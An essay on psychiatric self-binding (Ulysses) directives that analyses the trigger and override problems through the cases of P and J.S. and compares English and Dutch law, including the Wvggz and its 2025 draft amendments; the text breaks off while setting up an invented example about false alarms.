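# Trigger and override problems in psychiatric self-binding directives

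## What a self-binding directive is and the two questions it raises

A psychiatric self-binding directive is a statement in which a person, while well, consents to compulsory hospital admission or treatment during a later mental health crisis, when they expect to refuse it. Many writers call it a Ulysses contract. It is one kind of psychiatric advance directive, which is a statement someone makes, while they have capacity, about what treatment they want or refuse in a later crisis. Self-binding directives suit bipolar disorder and some psychotic illnesses best, because these often come in episodes with well periods in between, so a person can learn how an episode affects them and plan for the next one.

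### The case of P

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old man who used to work as an electrician. He has had manic episodes since early adulthood, each lasting a few months, and about twenty hospital admissions. Between episodes he is well. He keeps in close touch with his two grown-up children, follows an interest in music and talks about his illness with insight. During one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed.

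For three years P has asked his doctors to admit and treat him under compulsion as soon as an episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some control", because otherwise he gets overconfident and gets involved with people and activities that disrupt his life. He has been through compulsory treatment many times and hated it. He has also listed the signs that should prompt the doctors to act: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling, and talking about philosophical questions. P doubts that staying on medication, the obvious alternative, prevents episodes, though he accepts that drugs help once one has started. Gergel and Owen add that many people with the disorder never find a long-term regime that works.

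Mania is the elevated phase of bipolar disorder, and it usually builds up gradually. People have constant energy, need much less sleep, and lose their inhibitions and doubts. They spend, socialise or take drugs to excess, and many also become paranoid, angry or deluded. When manic, P has let strangers into his home who robbed him, and has gone out to challenge crack dealers. He has believed that he had read every book ever written, including future ones, and that the hospital was monitoring him through a device in his head. None of this seemed like illness to him at the time. He said afterwards that "everything seems so real you think that you are well".

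At such times P loses decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate and weigh a particular treatment decision and to express a choice. Gergel and Owen distinguish this from legal capacity, the standing to hold rights on an equal basis with others, which in their view no illness takes away. In mania, decision-making capacity fades as the episode worsens and returns with recovery, often in about a month. Both changes are gradual, so it is hard to tell exactly when P lost or regained capacity.

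Gergel and Owen cite an inpatient study that found impaired capacity in 97% of people admitted with mania, voluntarily or not. This figure is of little help in P's case, because he wants treatment before he is ill enough to be admitted. Their findings on the kind of impairment are more relevant to him. Patients in general hospitals who lack capacity have usually lost cognitive abilities. In mania, the loss of capacity is associated with poor insight into being ill and a failure of appreciation, which means the person can understand information in the abstract but can't apply it to himself. Someone in that state may argue fluently and still lack capacity, so the loss is easy to miss early on. It is presumably also easy to allege of a person who merely disagrees with the doctors.

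P's request refers to section 3 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, which governs admission for treatment in England and Wales. Two doctors must each state in writing that the patient has a mental disorder of a nature or degree that makes hospital treatment appropriate, that he needs the treatment for his own health or safety or to protect others, that nobody can provide it without detaining him, and that appropriate treatment is available. Detention can initially last up to six months, though Gergel and Owen note that the treating clinician or a tribunal may end it at any point. The grounds do not include the patient's capacity or anything he asked for while well.

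Clinicians typically place a man at the start of a manic episode below the threshold for intervention, although the word "health" might seem to cover him. They assess him as he presents, and at that stage he resists treatment and seems in control of the risks. His family recognises the early symptoms and often reports them, but the clinicians step in only after he has deteriorated badly. "They'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse," he says.

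Parliament has since voted to raise that threshold. Section 5 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* will require both that the patient or another person may come to serious harm without treatment and that treatment is necessary given the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm. The section is not yet in force, and Camden Council, in guidance for its practitioners, expects no substantial changes before 2027. The effect on P is unclear, because the threshold will be higher but "likelihood" leaves room for doctors to consider how his earlier episodes went.

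Gergel and Owen favour self-binding directives, and they chose P's case. His case is easy because he recovers fully between episodes and has asked for the same thing for years, but many real requests will be less clear-cut.

### How it differs from other advance documents

English law already offers P three ways to plan for a crisis. He could make an advance refusal under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies once he has lost capacity. But this only lets him refuse treatment, when he wants to request it, and mental health legislation can override the refusal. He could put his whole request in an advance statement of wishes, such as a crisis plan, but the statement is not binding and gives no doctor the power to detain him. Or he could use a lasting power of attorney to appoint a proxy, such as his brother or daughter, whose permission doctors must seek for treatment once he loses capacity.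 But mental health law takes over when treatment involves coercion or detention, and it gives the proxy no formal role.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a self-binding directive as one in which a person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke the agreement in the circumstances for which they wrote it. The person and a member of the treatment team both sign it. Some crisis plans also have both signatures, so a joint signature does not make a plan self-binding. A promise to accept restrictions on leave from the ward is not self-binding either if it holds only as long as the patient goes along with it.

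Few legal systems provide for self-binding directives. The Netherlands has done so since 2008, and Washington State has let people consent to psychiatric treatment in advance and waive the right to refuse it since 2003. The British reform does not go this far. Section 44 of the 2025 Act defines an "advance choice document" as a written statement of decisions, wishes or feelings for a time when the person lacks capacity. It requires health bodies to tell people about these documents and help some of them write one, but it creates no separate ground for detention. Gergel (2022), in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*, hoped that such documents could still partly serve as self-binding directives if people used them to ask for treatment and describe their own signs of illness. That will depend on how much weight the assessing doctors give them.

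### Ulysses and the early proposals

The name comes from Book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Odysseus, or Ulysses in Latin, wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to destruction. He stops his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast and leave him there even if he begs for release. The parallel with P is close and extends to the ropes, which Homer calls *argaleos*, a word that Gergel and Owen gloss as galling or painful. The parallel is weaker on timing, because psychiatric staff have no comparable landmark to show them when a directive takes effect. Odysseus's crew knew that the danger lay at a particular island, and they could see the ship approach it and leave it behind.

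*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the promotion of such directives to the 1970s, though most of the early literature dates from the 1980s. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) says the discussion began with recurrent mania. In response to the charge of paternalism, Howell and colleagues argued at the time that a clinician who refused to make such an arrangement with a willing patient was infringing the patient's liberty. In 1982 Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist famous for opposing involuntary treatment, proposed a "psychiatric will". It was mainly meant to let people rule out such treatment in advance, but Gergel points out that Szasz also meant it for "individuals who dread the power of psychosis and desire protection from it".

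Lawyers and ethicists soon objected. Ruth Macklin and Rebecca Dresser doubted that the law could make earlier consent absolutely binding on someone who later resists, since that would rank a past wish above a present one. Clinicians also had reason to fear liability whichever way they acted. Lundahl and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may explain why advance directives in American psychiatry ended up largely advisory.

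### The case of J.S. and the two questions

A case from the same period shows what happens when nobody has settled the matter beforehand. *Can a Subject Consent to a 'Ulysses Contract'?* (Morton Winston, Sally Winston, Paul Appelbaum and Nancy Rhoden, *Hastings Center Report*, 1982) presents the case, and Futility Closet's blog post *The Ulysses Contract* summarises it. J.S. was 24 and had schizophrenia. The drug Prolixin relieved his psychosis but gave him tardive dyskinesia, a condition that worsens with time and made his tongue and limbs move involuntarily. His therapist heard of an experimental programme that might reduce these movements, and J.S. signed the consent forms. The protocol began by stopping all his medication. Without Prolixin he became psychotic again, and in that state he refused the experimental drug.

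The research unit's legal counsel decided that J.S.'s earlier consent did not override his later refusal, so the unit withdrew him from the programme. When he was back on his antipsychotic, he learned what had happened and begged for another chance.

His plea is a reason to think that the refusal did not express what he wanted on reflection, though it does not show that counsel was wrong. J.S. had consented to a treatment, whereas a self-binding directive would also have said what the staff should do if he refused it. The staff could hardly doubt that J.S. was psychotic, and the dispute was over how much his earlier consent should count. In P's case, the first dispute is over whether he is ill enough yet for anyone to act.

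These are the two questions that any self-binding directive has to answer.

- The trigger question: by what criterion, and on whose finding, does it count as established that the state foreseen in the directive has arrived?
- The override question: once that state has arrived, may others act on the person's earlier consent against the refusal the person is making now?

The criterion in the trigger question, called the trigger criterion, may be a list of warning signs, lost capacity, serious harm or some combination of these. The certifier is the person or body whose finding counts, and activation is the step from that finding to authorised compulsory care. The trigger question is mostly about the facts and who may rule on them. The override question is about authority, and better evidence about the patient's condition would not by itself answer it. Much depends on whether the patient is making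 a competent refusal, meaning that they still have decision-making capacity for the treatment in question.

| | The person lacks capacity for this decision | The person still has capacity for it |
|---|---|---|
| The foreseen state has arrived | The usual case for a directive: earlier consent stands against a refusal the person cannot properly weigh. | The warning signs are real, but the refusal is competent. Supporters of directives disagree about whether the earlier consent may prevail. |
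| The foreseen state has not arrived | The directive does not apply. An infection, say, has left the person delirious, and any compulsion needs another legal basis. | The directive does not apply. A well person is declining treatment, and forcing it on them is plain coercion. |

In both cells of the upper row, a certifier who finds that the state has arrived is right, but the two refusals deserve very different degrees of respect. J.S. belongs in that row, though his psychosis alone is not enough to determine which cell. Lundahl and colleagues cite the MacArthur Treatment Competency Study of the 1990s, which found most patients with schizophrenia competent to decide about treatment, and linked incompetence to disorganised thinking more than to delusions or hallucinations alone. P is hard to place because "Even if I seem to still have some control" may mean that his control will be only apparent,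 or that he wants the doctors to act while he still has some. Gallagher, whom Gergel and Owen quote, held that a Ulysses clause must by its nature try to bind even a person who is technically competent. Gergel and Owen reject this. In their model, the warning signs should lead to an assessment of capacity, and anyone who still has capacity may revoke the directive.

The questions interact because an answer to the override question depends on a correct finding that the trigger has been met. Suppose that P, in good health, books a trip and starts discussing philosophy, and a certifier reads this as the start of mania. The staff believe they are in the upper left cell, where a respectable argument supports them, usually from precedent autonomy, the claim that choices made with capacity keep their authority after it is lost. In fact they are in the lower right, coercing a competent man, and the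 argument does not justify this even if it is sound. P complains of the opposite mistake, in which mania has begun and nobody will say so. Participants in Potthoff and colleagues' German interviews and focus group feared both errors. One professional imagined a relative pulling out the directive in the middle of a family quarrel and announcing that "now the time has come".

Requiring proof of lost capacity before activation would empty the upper right cell and remove much of the philosophical difficulty. It would also make both questions depend on a single finding, at the stage of the illness when that finding is hardest to make. The earlier a directive takes effect, the more damage it can prevent, but the more likely the person can still decide. Gergel and colleagues therefore identify the main concern about these directives as how to be sure that capacity is impaired when the directive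 is used for early intervention.

The refusal itself can also become evidence that the trigger has been met. Gergel includes a sudden reluctance to follow one's usual treatment among the personal signs of lost capacity that a directive might list. For many people that will be an accurate sign, learned over several episodes. But if P listed it and then turned down treatment for ordinary reasons while well, his refusal would count towards a finding that he had lost capacity, and that finding would allow others to ignore the refusal.

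## How Dutch law activates a directive, and how it has worked

Under Dutch law, a judge decides whether a self-binding directive has been triggered. The legislature introduced this rule by amending the Bopz Act, which then governed compulsory admission to psychiatric hospitals (*Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen*, Staatsblad, 2006). The amendment took effect in 2008, and the Wvggz replaced it in January 2020 with different conditions. In 2025 the government published a draft that would revise the procedure again. For someone like P, the three versions differ mainly in whether anyone has to find serious harm before acting, and in how long it takes to get from warning signs to lawful compulsion.

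### From drafting to court order under the 2006 Act

Anyone aged sixteen or over could make a directive if they were able to decide about admission, stay and treatment in a psychiatric hospital. They wrote it with a psychiatrist from the hospital where they wanted to stay. The document described the circumstances in which the person wanted admission, the treatment they wanted there and how long it should last, up to six weeks. A patient advocate, who did not work for the hospital, gave advice on request.

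A second psychiatrist, who had recently examined the person and took no part in the treatment, then had to certify that the person had understood the directive and its consequences when making it. The certificate also had to state that the planned stay and treatment could improve the person's condition until they were capable of "a reasonable appreciation" of their interests regarding treatment, the Dutch statutory term for decision-making capacity. The Act left it to the person and the drafting psychiatrist to judge whether the listed circumstances were good predictors of an episode, and nobody had to certify this.

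The person and both psychiatrists signed. Certified copies went to at least one person of the maker's choice, to the health inspectorate and to the treating clinician, if different from the drafting psychiatrist. The chief inspector kept a register. A directive expired after a year unless the parties renewed it by repeating these steps. P has been asking for the same thing for three years, which in the Netherlands would have required three certificates of capacity.

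Activation then went as follows.

1. The drafting psychiatrist, the treating clinician if there was another, or a chosen person who held a copy asked for a court order.
2. With the request came a statement from a psychiatrist who had recently examined the person but was not treating them, showing that the described circumstances had arisen.
3. The public prosecutor petitioned the court, unless the request was manifestly unfounded.
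4. The judge decided as soon as possible, and at the latest five days after the prosecutor filed the petition.

The judge could grant the order only if they found that the described circumstances had arisen and that the person would not accept admission, stay or treatment. They did not have to find danger, the usual ground for compulsory admission at the time, because Article 34a let people bind themselves "although" their disorder did not lead them to cause any. This is very close to what P wants. He could have listed fast speech, grandiosity and "bible-bashing", and a judge who found them present could have sent him to hospital before he had lost anything.

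The Act also gave P's family a larger role than English law does. Under article 34g, a daughter with a copy of the directive could have made the request herself, though she would still have needed the statement from an uninvolved psychiatrist. That statement could be hard to get, because the psychiatrist had to have examined P recently, and one of P's warning signs is that he goes travelling.

The five-day limit covered only the last stage, the judge's ruling. The new articles set no deadline for finding the psychiatrist or for the prosecutor's decision to petition, so a directive could be slow to take effect even if every judge ruled on time.

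Once the person was in hospital, the only treatment staff could give without consent was the treatment in the directive. If they failed to give it, the patient or the chosen person could complain in writing to the hospital's board. Laws on advance directives do not always offer a remedy for non-enforcement, but this one helped only people who had already been admitted. When the treatment ended, the inspector had to investigate whether it had followed the directive.

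The Act also allowed a more limited directive, in which a person who expected to enter hospital on the ordinary danger ground consented only to treatment. The hospital could then give that treatment even if the patient resisted. If the authorities detained someone on ordinary grounds while a self-binding order was in force, the order lapsed, but its treatment provisions continued as a directive of this limited kind.

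### Capacity on the way in and on the way out

Neither of the judge's two findings concerned decision-making capacity, but the rule for discharge did. Under article 34o, the medical director had to discharge the patient as soon as the order expired or the patient was capable of a reasonable appreciation of their interests regarding treatment.

Read literally, these provisions can conflict. Suppose P's listed signs have appeared and he refuses admission, but he can still understand and weigh the decision. A judge could have ordered his admission, but the medical director would then have had to discharge him on arrival because the condition for discharge was already met.

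The drafters presumably assumed that the circumstances in a directive would always involve lost capacity. The second psychiatrist's certificate suggests the same assumption, since treatment cannot restore a capacity that the person still has. On that assumption, the arrangement is practical because capacity is hard to judge from a single examination early in a manic episode, and staff on a ward can watch someone for several days. But a person who turns out to have had capacity all along has been confined for however long the staff took to notice. Article 34o limited that confinement but did not prevent it.

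The rule on withdrawal was stricter about capacity. The person could withdraw a directive at any time during the year, but needed a fresh certificate from an uninvolved psychiatrist unless the drafting psychiatrist agreed. Without some such rule, a directive would be useless against mania, because P could cancel it in the first week of an episode. But the rule also meant that a well person who had changed his mind, and whose psychiatrist disagreed, had to prove his capacity or wait for the year to run out. The text in Staatsblad also listed the drafting psychiatrist's signature among the formalities for a withdrawal, yet the Act had no provision for a psychiatrist who opposed the withdrawal and declined to sign. The Act left open the ethical question of whether such hurdles are fair to someone with capacity.

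### What changed in 2020

The Bopz Act, which dated from 1994, did not distinguish between psychiatry, dementia care and care for people with intellectual disabilities, according to the *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg en Wet zorg en dwang* by the Raad voor de rechtspraak (2025), the council for the judiciary. The Wvggz covers only psychiatry and separates compulsory care from admission. A court now authorises particular forms of care, such as medication, supervision, restrictions on visits or a hospital stay, and some of these can be applied at home. A directive can therefore request compulsory care without a hospital stay.

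The rules on directives are in articles 4:1 to 4:3. The government's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, a version of the Wvggz that it published for consultation, prints the existing wording and the proposed wording together. The bill itself, *Wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg, de Wet zorg en dwang*, makes it possible to separate them. The present rules compare with the old ones like this:

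| | 2006 Act, in force from 2008 | Wvggz, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the directive | The person and a hospital psychiatrist | The person and the clinician responsible for their care |
| Who confirms capacity | A psychiatrist not involved in the treatment | An independent doctor or another designated expert |
| Who signs | The person and both psychiatrists | The person, the responsible clinician and the medical director |
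| Longest period of compulsion | Six weeks | Whatever maximum the directive sets |
| How long the directive is valid | One year, renewable | Whatever period the directive sets |
| What the judge has to find | The described circumstances and a lack of willingness | The described circumstances and the general criteria for compulsory care |
| Deadline for the judge | Five days from the petition | Three working days from the petition |
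| Withdrawal | A new certificate, unless the drafting psychiatrist agrees | The same steps as for making a directive |

The new directive is more flexible and leaves more of its content up to the person. It must also state when the compulsory care should end and which relatives or friends the staff should contact once the circumstances arise. But without the yearly renewal, a directive and its capacity statement can now be several years old when someone needs them.

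Withdrawing a directive has become harder, at least under the text of the law. Article 4:3 applies the rules for making a directive to withdrawing one, without the old exception for cases where the psychiatrist agrees. On a strict reading, even if P and his clinician both wanted to withdraw the directive, they would still need an independent statement of his capacity and the medical director's signature.

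Relatives can no longer go directly to the prosecutor. Under article 5:3 the prosecutor may prepare a petition on their own initiative or at the request of the municipality, a medical director, a care professional, certain forensic care providers or the police. A relative has to report to the municipality, which has up to fourteen days to investigate, a long time in a manic episode. If the municipality sees no need for compulsory care, a spouse, parent or other close relative can still insist that it send the case to the prosecutor. P's daughter would still get a telephone call when the circumstances arose, but holding a copy would no longer allow her to start the procedure.

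The articles do not mention a central register. Certified copies of a directive go to the prosecutor, the care provider and the person's representative, among others. When the prosecutor starts preparing an ordinary petition, he or she must pass any directive to the medical director. The directive should come to light then, but a person in crisis may reach a ward by a quicker route.

### Whether the judge must find serious harm

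Accounts of Dutch law differ on whether a judge must now find serious harm as well as the circumstances described in the directive. Under the 2006 Act, the judge needed to find only the circumstances. One can read article 4:1 of the Wvggz as keeping that rule, because it requires the directive to describe the circumstances in which compulsory care must follow in order to prevent serious harm. On that reading, P himself decides in advance that fast speech and grandiosity lead to serious harm, and the judge only has to check whether they are present.

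The rest of the statute counts against this reading. Article 3:1 lists the legal bases for compulsory care, and a directive is not one of them. The legal basis is a care authorisation, a court order that the directive supports. Article 3:3 sets the conditions for compulsory care on any of the listed bases. The person's behaviour must result from a mental disorder and lead to serious harm. There must also be no voluntary option and no less burdensome alternative that would work, and the care must be proportionate and likely to be effective. Article 3:3 has no exception for directives, whereas article 34a of the old law had an explicit one.

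The government reads the Act in the same way. The state secretaries responsible write in the general part of their explanatory memorandum to the 2025 bill, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, that the judge checks for both the criteria for compulsory care and the circumstances in the directive, and also whether the forms of care in it can take away the serious harm. A judge must therefore find serious harm as well as the circumstances in the directive. This conclusion rests more on the statute and the government's explanation than on case law. In its advice on the bill, the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2025) discusses problems that had come up in its rulings since 2020, and self-binding directives are not among them.

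How much this limits early intervention depends on the meaning of serious harm, which is broad. Article 1:1 includes a considerable risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. It covers danger to life, serious injury, serious psychological, material or financial damage, severe neglect and social ruin, whether to the person or to someone else. It even covers a person whose annoying behaviour provokes others to aggression. A judge who knows what P lost in earlier episodes could reasonably find a considerable risk of serious financial damage when the same signs return.

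So the directive can help to prove the harm, because it records what the signs have led to before, but it cannot replace the court's finding of harm. At the very start of an episode, when P is talking fast and little else is wrong, a judge might well decide that the risk is not yet considerable. Under the 2006 Act, the same judge could have ordered admission. The main advantage of a directive is now speed. An ordinary care authorisation allows four weeks for preparation and three weeks for the court's decision, the latter inferred from the time limits that Hoge Raad discusses. With a directive, the court has three working days.

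Capacity also matters again when a judge decides whether to grant a care authorisation. Under Article 2:1(6) of the Wvggz, the person's wishes about compulsory care prevail, with two exceptions. The first applies when the person lacks capacity in the matter and their wish goes against their own interests. The second applies when there is acute danger to the person's life, a considerable risk of serious damage to somebody else, or a threat to general safety. In a 2022 ruling, the Supreme Court required judges to assess capacity under this article before they grant an authorisation. If the medical statement does not deal with capacity, the judge has to obtain a separate statement from an independent doctor or clinical psychologist, and adjourn the case if necessary. *Reactie deNLggz en NVvP op internetconsultatie Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd* (2025), the response to the bill by the trade association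 for mental health providers (de Nederlandse ggz) and the psychiatrists' association (NVvP), quotes the ruling.

The ruling concerned care authorisations in general, which include those based on a directive. If it applies in full, a competent refusal by P would defeat his own directive unless his life was in acute danger or other people were at serious risk. Losing his furniture would not be enough. A lawyer could argue that the directive is the wish to honour, since article 2:1(6) refers to the person's wishes without ranking present wishes above earlier ones. But the article-by-article part of the explanatory memorandum, *Memorie van toelichting*, describes the directive as a way to take account of people's wishes when they can no longer state them, which suggests that the government had loss of capacity in mind. Whether capacity should be a criterion at all is also disputed.

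An adjournment to assess capacity is also hard to fit within a three-day deadline. De Nederlandse ggz and NVvP point out that the court's authorisation permits compulsory care but does not oblige anyone to give it. The responsible clinician must still assess capacity again and formally decide which forms of care are needed at that moment, so P might not receive care even if the court authorises it.

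### Where activation has failed

The best evidence on how this works in practice is a small interview study. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle and colleagues, 2023) reports 21 interviews in the Netherlands, seven with service users and most of the others with professionals. The participants had experience of directives, so they were well placed to describe what happens when someone tries to use one. But the sample is a favourable one, because it largely leaves out people who decided against a directive or had never heard of them. The study can show that a certain kind of failure occurs, but not how often.

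Four of the accounts describe problems with activation. In one, professionals dismissed a sister's warning that things were going wrong. In another, the authorisation did not arrive within its three-day limit. Participants also described people whose mental state broke down (decompensated) faster than the procedure could run. In the fourth, staff discovered the directive a week after the person was admitted.

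These failures have different causes, and a faster court would fix only some of them. The sister's case failed at the first step, where somebody has to believe that the foreseen state has arrived. It resembles the complaint of P's family in England, although there the law sets the threshold too high for clinicians to act, while here a directive existed that was meant to lower it. No judge could correct the mistake because no petition reached one. The old right of a chosen person to make the request would have given such a sister another option, though she would still have had to find a psychiatrist who agreed with her.

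A quicker procedure would help with the missed deadline and the rapid decompensation, and there is a proposal to have courts decide within 24 hours. The trigger and the court were irrelevant in the case where the directive surfaced after a week, because the people treating the patient did not know what the patient had asked for. A register that wards can consult at night would do more to prevent this than any change in the criteria.

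The government also reports the delays described in the interviews. In the general memorandum, the state secretaries write that the current Act does not fully set out the procedure for an authorisation based on a directive. Because of this uncertainty, practitioners rarely use directives. As a precaution, they apply instead for an ordinary care authorisation or a crisis measure, which is an emergency order by the mayor when serious harm is imminent. When practitioners do try to use a directive, the application takes too long, and they sometimes have to ask for a crisis measure after all. The state secretaries concede that this is exactly what the person made the directive to avoid.

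Participants in a meeting that the ministry held in May 2024 gave a similar account. They were two nurse specialists, a nurse training to become one, a medical director and a member of a medical director's secretariat. They said that the procedure was not always clear, that directives were not often used, and that staff soon turned to an ordinary authorisation if the conditions in a directive did not match the situation. Five people are a weak basis for a national conclusion, but their last remark points to a problem that the procedure cannot solve. If P describes his signs more precisely, a judge can check them more easily, but his next episode is also more likely to differ from the description.

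Reliable figures on the uptake of directives are scarce. The memorandum describes the use of all the Wvggz's instruments for self-direction as low, citing the example of the plan of action, which a person draws up with family or friends to avoid compulsory care. In 2022, courts granted a care authorisation in 15,239 cases, of which 856, or just under 6%, had such a plan. This figure excludes directives. Directives are probably rarer, since they require an independent capacity statement and three signatures and people have to make them while they are well, but that is a guess based on the procedure.

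Uptake may be low because some people do not want to bind themselves and others were never offered a directive. The memorandum attributes it to professionals avoiding an unclear procedure, which fits its account of staff choosing another route even when a patient has a directive. This explains less well why so few people write one, unless clinicians who do not trust directives also do not mention them.

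### The 2025 draft Evaluation Act

The government's remedy is in the draft Evaluation Act, which would amend both the Wvggz and its sister act for dementia and intellectual disability. An official evaluation concluded in October 2022 that the two acts were not yet achieving enough of their aims. The draft would add nine articles on self-binding, 4:4 to 4:12.

Most of them set out the missing procedure. When the responsible clinician concludes that the circumstances described in the directive have arisen and that the criteria for compulsory care are met, he or she tells the medical director. The medical director informs the person, their lawyer and the prosecutor, and obtains a statement from a psychiatrist. The statement must cover the person's current health, whether their behaviour is leading to serious harm and whether the circumstances in the directive are present. The medical director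 then assesses the same points and sends the prosecutor a proposal with the directive and the care plan. If the prosecutor agrees that the person meets the criteria, he or she files a petition without delay, and the court has three working days to decide.

This would make clear that serious harm and the described circumstances are both required. It would also give the responsible clinician the power to start the process. The new articles don't give relatives that power, so the sister in Van Melle and colleagues' study would be no better off.

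The real novelty is temporary forced care. Under article 4:11, the responsible clinician could begin compulsory care before the judge has ruled, on three conditions:

- the prosecutor has filed a petition for an authorisation based on the directive;
- the circumstances described in the directive are present;
- the general criteria for forced care are met, including serious harm.

The clinician can use only forms of care that appear in the proposal for the authorisation, and only until the judge rules or the deadline for the ruling passes. The decision must be in writing, with reasons. The person and their lawyer receive a copy, and the person can complain about the decision.

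For this short period the clinician replaces the judge as certifier. This shifts less power than it may seem to, because several people have already looked at the case by then. A petition exists only if a psychiatrist has given a statement, the medical director has made a proposal and the prosecutor has accepted it. The temporary care covers only the gap between petition and ruling, which is three working days, or five days if a weekend falls in between. It does not cover the time before the petition, when the psychiatrist has to examine the person and the papers have to go back and forth. The new articles call for speed at some of these stages but set no number of days. If people decompensate faster than the procedure moves, much of the damage may happen before the new power is available.

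The bill allows temporary care in more cases than its general memorandum describes. In the memorandum, the state secretaries present temporary care as a solution for cases in which serious harm threatens or has begun and the court's ruling "can no longer be awaited". Article 4:11 has no such condition. A clinician who met the three requirements could start at once, even if waiting for the ruling would do no harm, subject only to the Wvggz's general rule that compulsory care must be proportionate and a last resort. If the government wants the power only for urgent cases, the article should include that condition.

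The human rights assessment also has a gap. The state secretaries test temporary care against the rights to private life and bodily integrity, and find it justified, partly because the person helped to write the directive and agreed to it. They do not discuss the right to liberty here, although they list it as relevant a page earlier and a directive can include admission to a closed ward. Earlier consent is also weakest as a justification when a court has not yet confirmed that the foreseen state has arrived, because if the clinician is wrong about that, the person never consented to the care being given.

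The Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) advised on the draft bill on 1 July 2025. It did not comment on self-binding or temporary forced care, but this does not imply approval. It did object to a related change, the deletion of the rule that a provider may give compulsory care only after receiving a copy of the order. The government sees this rule as a source of delay. The Court replied that the rule is one of the provisions meant to guarantee that nobody receives compulsory care without a legal basis, and asked the government to explain why the reasons given could justify removing it. Article 4:11 involves the same tension between acting quickly and having a court check first.

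The professional associations De Nederlandse ggz and NVvP want to simplify the rules further. They ask the minister to drop the independent statement of capacity when a person makes a directive, arguing that it duplicates the assessment by the psychiatrist who writes the directive with the patient. This would make directives easier to make, which has some value because so few are in use. But the independent assessor is the only outsider who has to be involved at the drafting stage. The patient advocate, who is also independent of the provider, helps only if the patient asks. Without that assessor, and with article 4:11 in force, the same clinician could help P write his directive, vouch for his capacity to make it, decide two years later that the circumstances had arisen and start treating him against his will before a judge had seen the case. The associations also want to remove article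 2:1(6), the provision behind the judge's assessment of capacity, arguing that the clinician will assess capacity when the care begins.

By late 2026 the proposal had not changed the law. The government had planned to send the bill to the House of Representatives in the last quarter of that year. Articles 4:1 to 4:3 still apply as they have since 2020, so a clinician with a directive must wait for the court or ask the mayor for the crisis measure that the patient hoped to avoid.

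## What counts as the foreseen state: danger, warning signs or lost capacity

Dutch law has used three criteria for deciding that the foreseen state has arrived. Under the 2006 Act the judge looked for the warning signs in the directive. Since 2020 the judge has had to find serious harm as well, and a Supreme Court ruling has brought in capacity. In general terms, the three criteria are:

- **Danger:** the person has suffered or caused serious harm, or is likely to.
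- **Warning signs:** the person shows behaviours that the directive lists as marks of a coming episode.
- **Lost capacity:** the person no longer has decision-making capacity for the treatment in question.

Warning signs, danger and lost capacity can begin at different times in one episode. Suppose P starts talking fast and planning a journey in the first week, lets strangers into his flat in the third, and has lost his furniture by the fifth. The warning signs appear in the first week, and the danger is plain by the third. He loses capacity at some point during the episode, but nobody could say on which day.

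### Danger

Danger has some advantages as a trigger. Outsiders can check an overdrawn account or a fight in the street without a theory of P's mental state, and the trigger poses little risk to people who are merely odd. But P wants a directive so that he can avoid the harm, and a trigger that applies only once the harm has happened is too late.

Gergel and Owen trace the 2006 Dutch amendment to service-user organisations with the same complaint. The liberal reforms of 1994 had tied compulsory admission to immediate risk, and the organisations wanted people to be able to arrange treatment for themselves at a lower threshold.

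In some episodes the danger also develops very quickly. Kay Jamison, an American clinical psychologist who has bipolar disorder, describes a mixed state, in which the energy of mania combines with the despair of depression. Her grand ideas "of an hour ago" suddenly seemed absurd, and she took a massive overdose of lithium. She later wrote an agreement asking for hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy in such a state, even if she is unwilling. If a trigger had required evident danger, her doctors might have had less than an hour to act.

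A legislature can let a directive take effect earlier by counting the risk of harm as well as harm itself, as the Wvggz does. Somebody then has to predict the harm, and the best evidence about P is that he is talking fast and planning a journey, as he was before he lost his car. Judging danger in this wider sense mostly means judging warning signs, but the likely outcome must also be sufficiently serious. That requirement may be worth keeping, since it would stop anyone from using a directive against episodes that have never done the person much damage.

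Danger may also be the wrong reason for acting. When Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, those who endorsed self-binding did so mainly because their thinking was distorted when they were unwell and this affected their decisions, and less because they wanted to avoid risk. This makes sense, because people who are thinking clearly also take grave risks with their money and safety, and few people think that this alone entitles a doctor to detain them.

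### Warning signs

Warning signs come early, and the person chooses them from experience. Many people talk about philosophy or travel at short notice, and these signs on P's list matter only because they came before his earlier episodes. A useful sign is one the person rarely shows when well and often shows when an episode is starting. Few behaviours meet both conditions well, and the early signs of mania are especially hard to distinguish from a good mood.

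*Choosing to limit choice* (Berghmans and van der Zanden, 2012) gives an example of a Dutch directive that relied on warning signs. According to Gergel and Owen, a woman with bipolar disorder had agreed to six weeks of compulsory admission and treatment if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglecting herself (a smell of urine, for instance) and a "basic rejecting attitude".

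Gergel and Owen object that such signs overlap a good deal with ordinary variation in how people behave. They argue that without a capacity assessment, it remains unclear whether the woman is unable to decide about treatment. For example, if she gives a dinner in December and spends more than usual on presents, one ordinary occasion could count as two signs. The rejecting attitude is more worrying, because her annoyance at being examined for mania could count as the second sign.

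The objection is slightly too strong as a description of Dutch law at the time, which required the hospital to discharge her once she had capacity, but didn't require anyone to find that she had lost capacity before she was admitted. Berghmans and van der Zanden worry more about too many rules than too few, and argue that detailed regulation threatens the empowerment that self-binding was meant to bring. A further assessment would add to the regulatory burden. Whether it is worth having depends largely on how many false alarms the warning signs produce without it.

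### An invented example of false alarms

No study supplies the figures needed to answer that, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a directive lists eight signs, each of which appears in 5% of the weeks when the person is well and 40% of the weeks when an episode is beginning. Within either kind of week, the signs are independent, so the presence of one doesn't make another more likely. Onset weeks make up 4% of all weeks, or about two a year.

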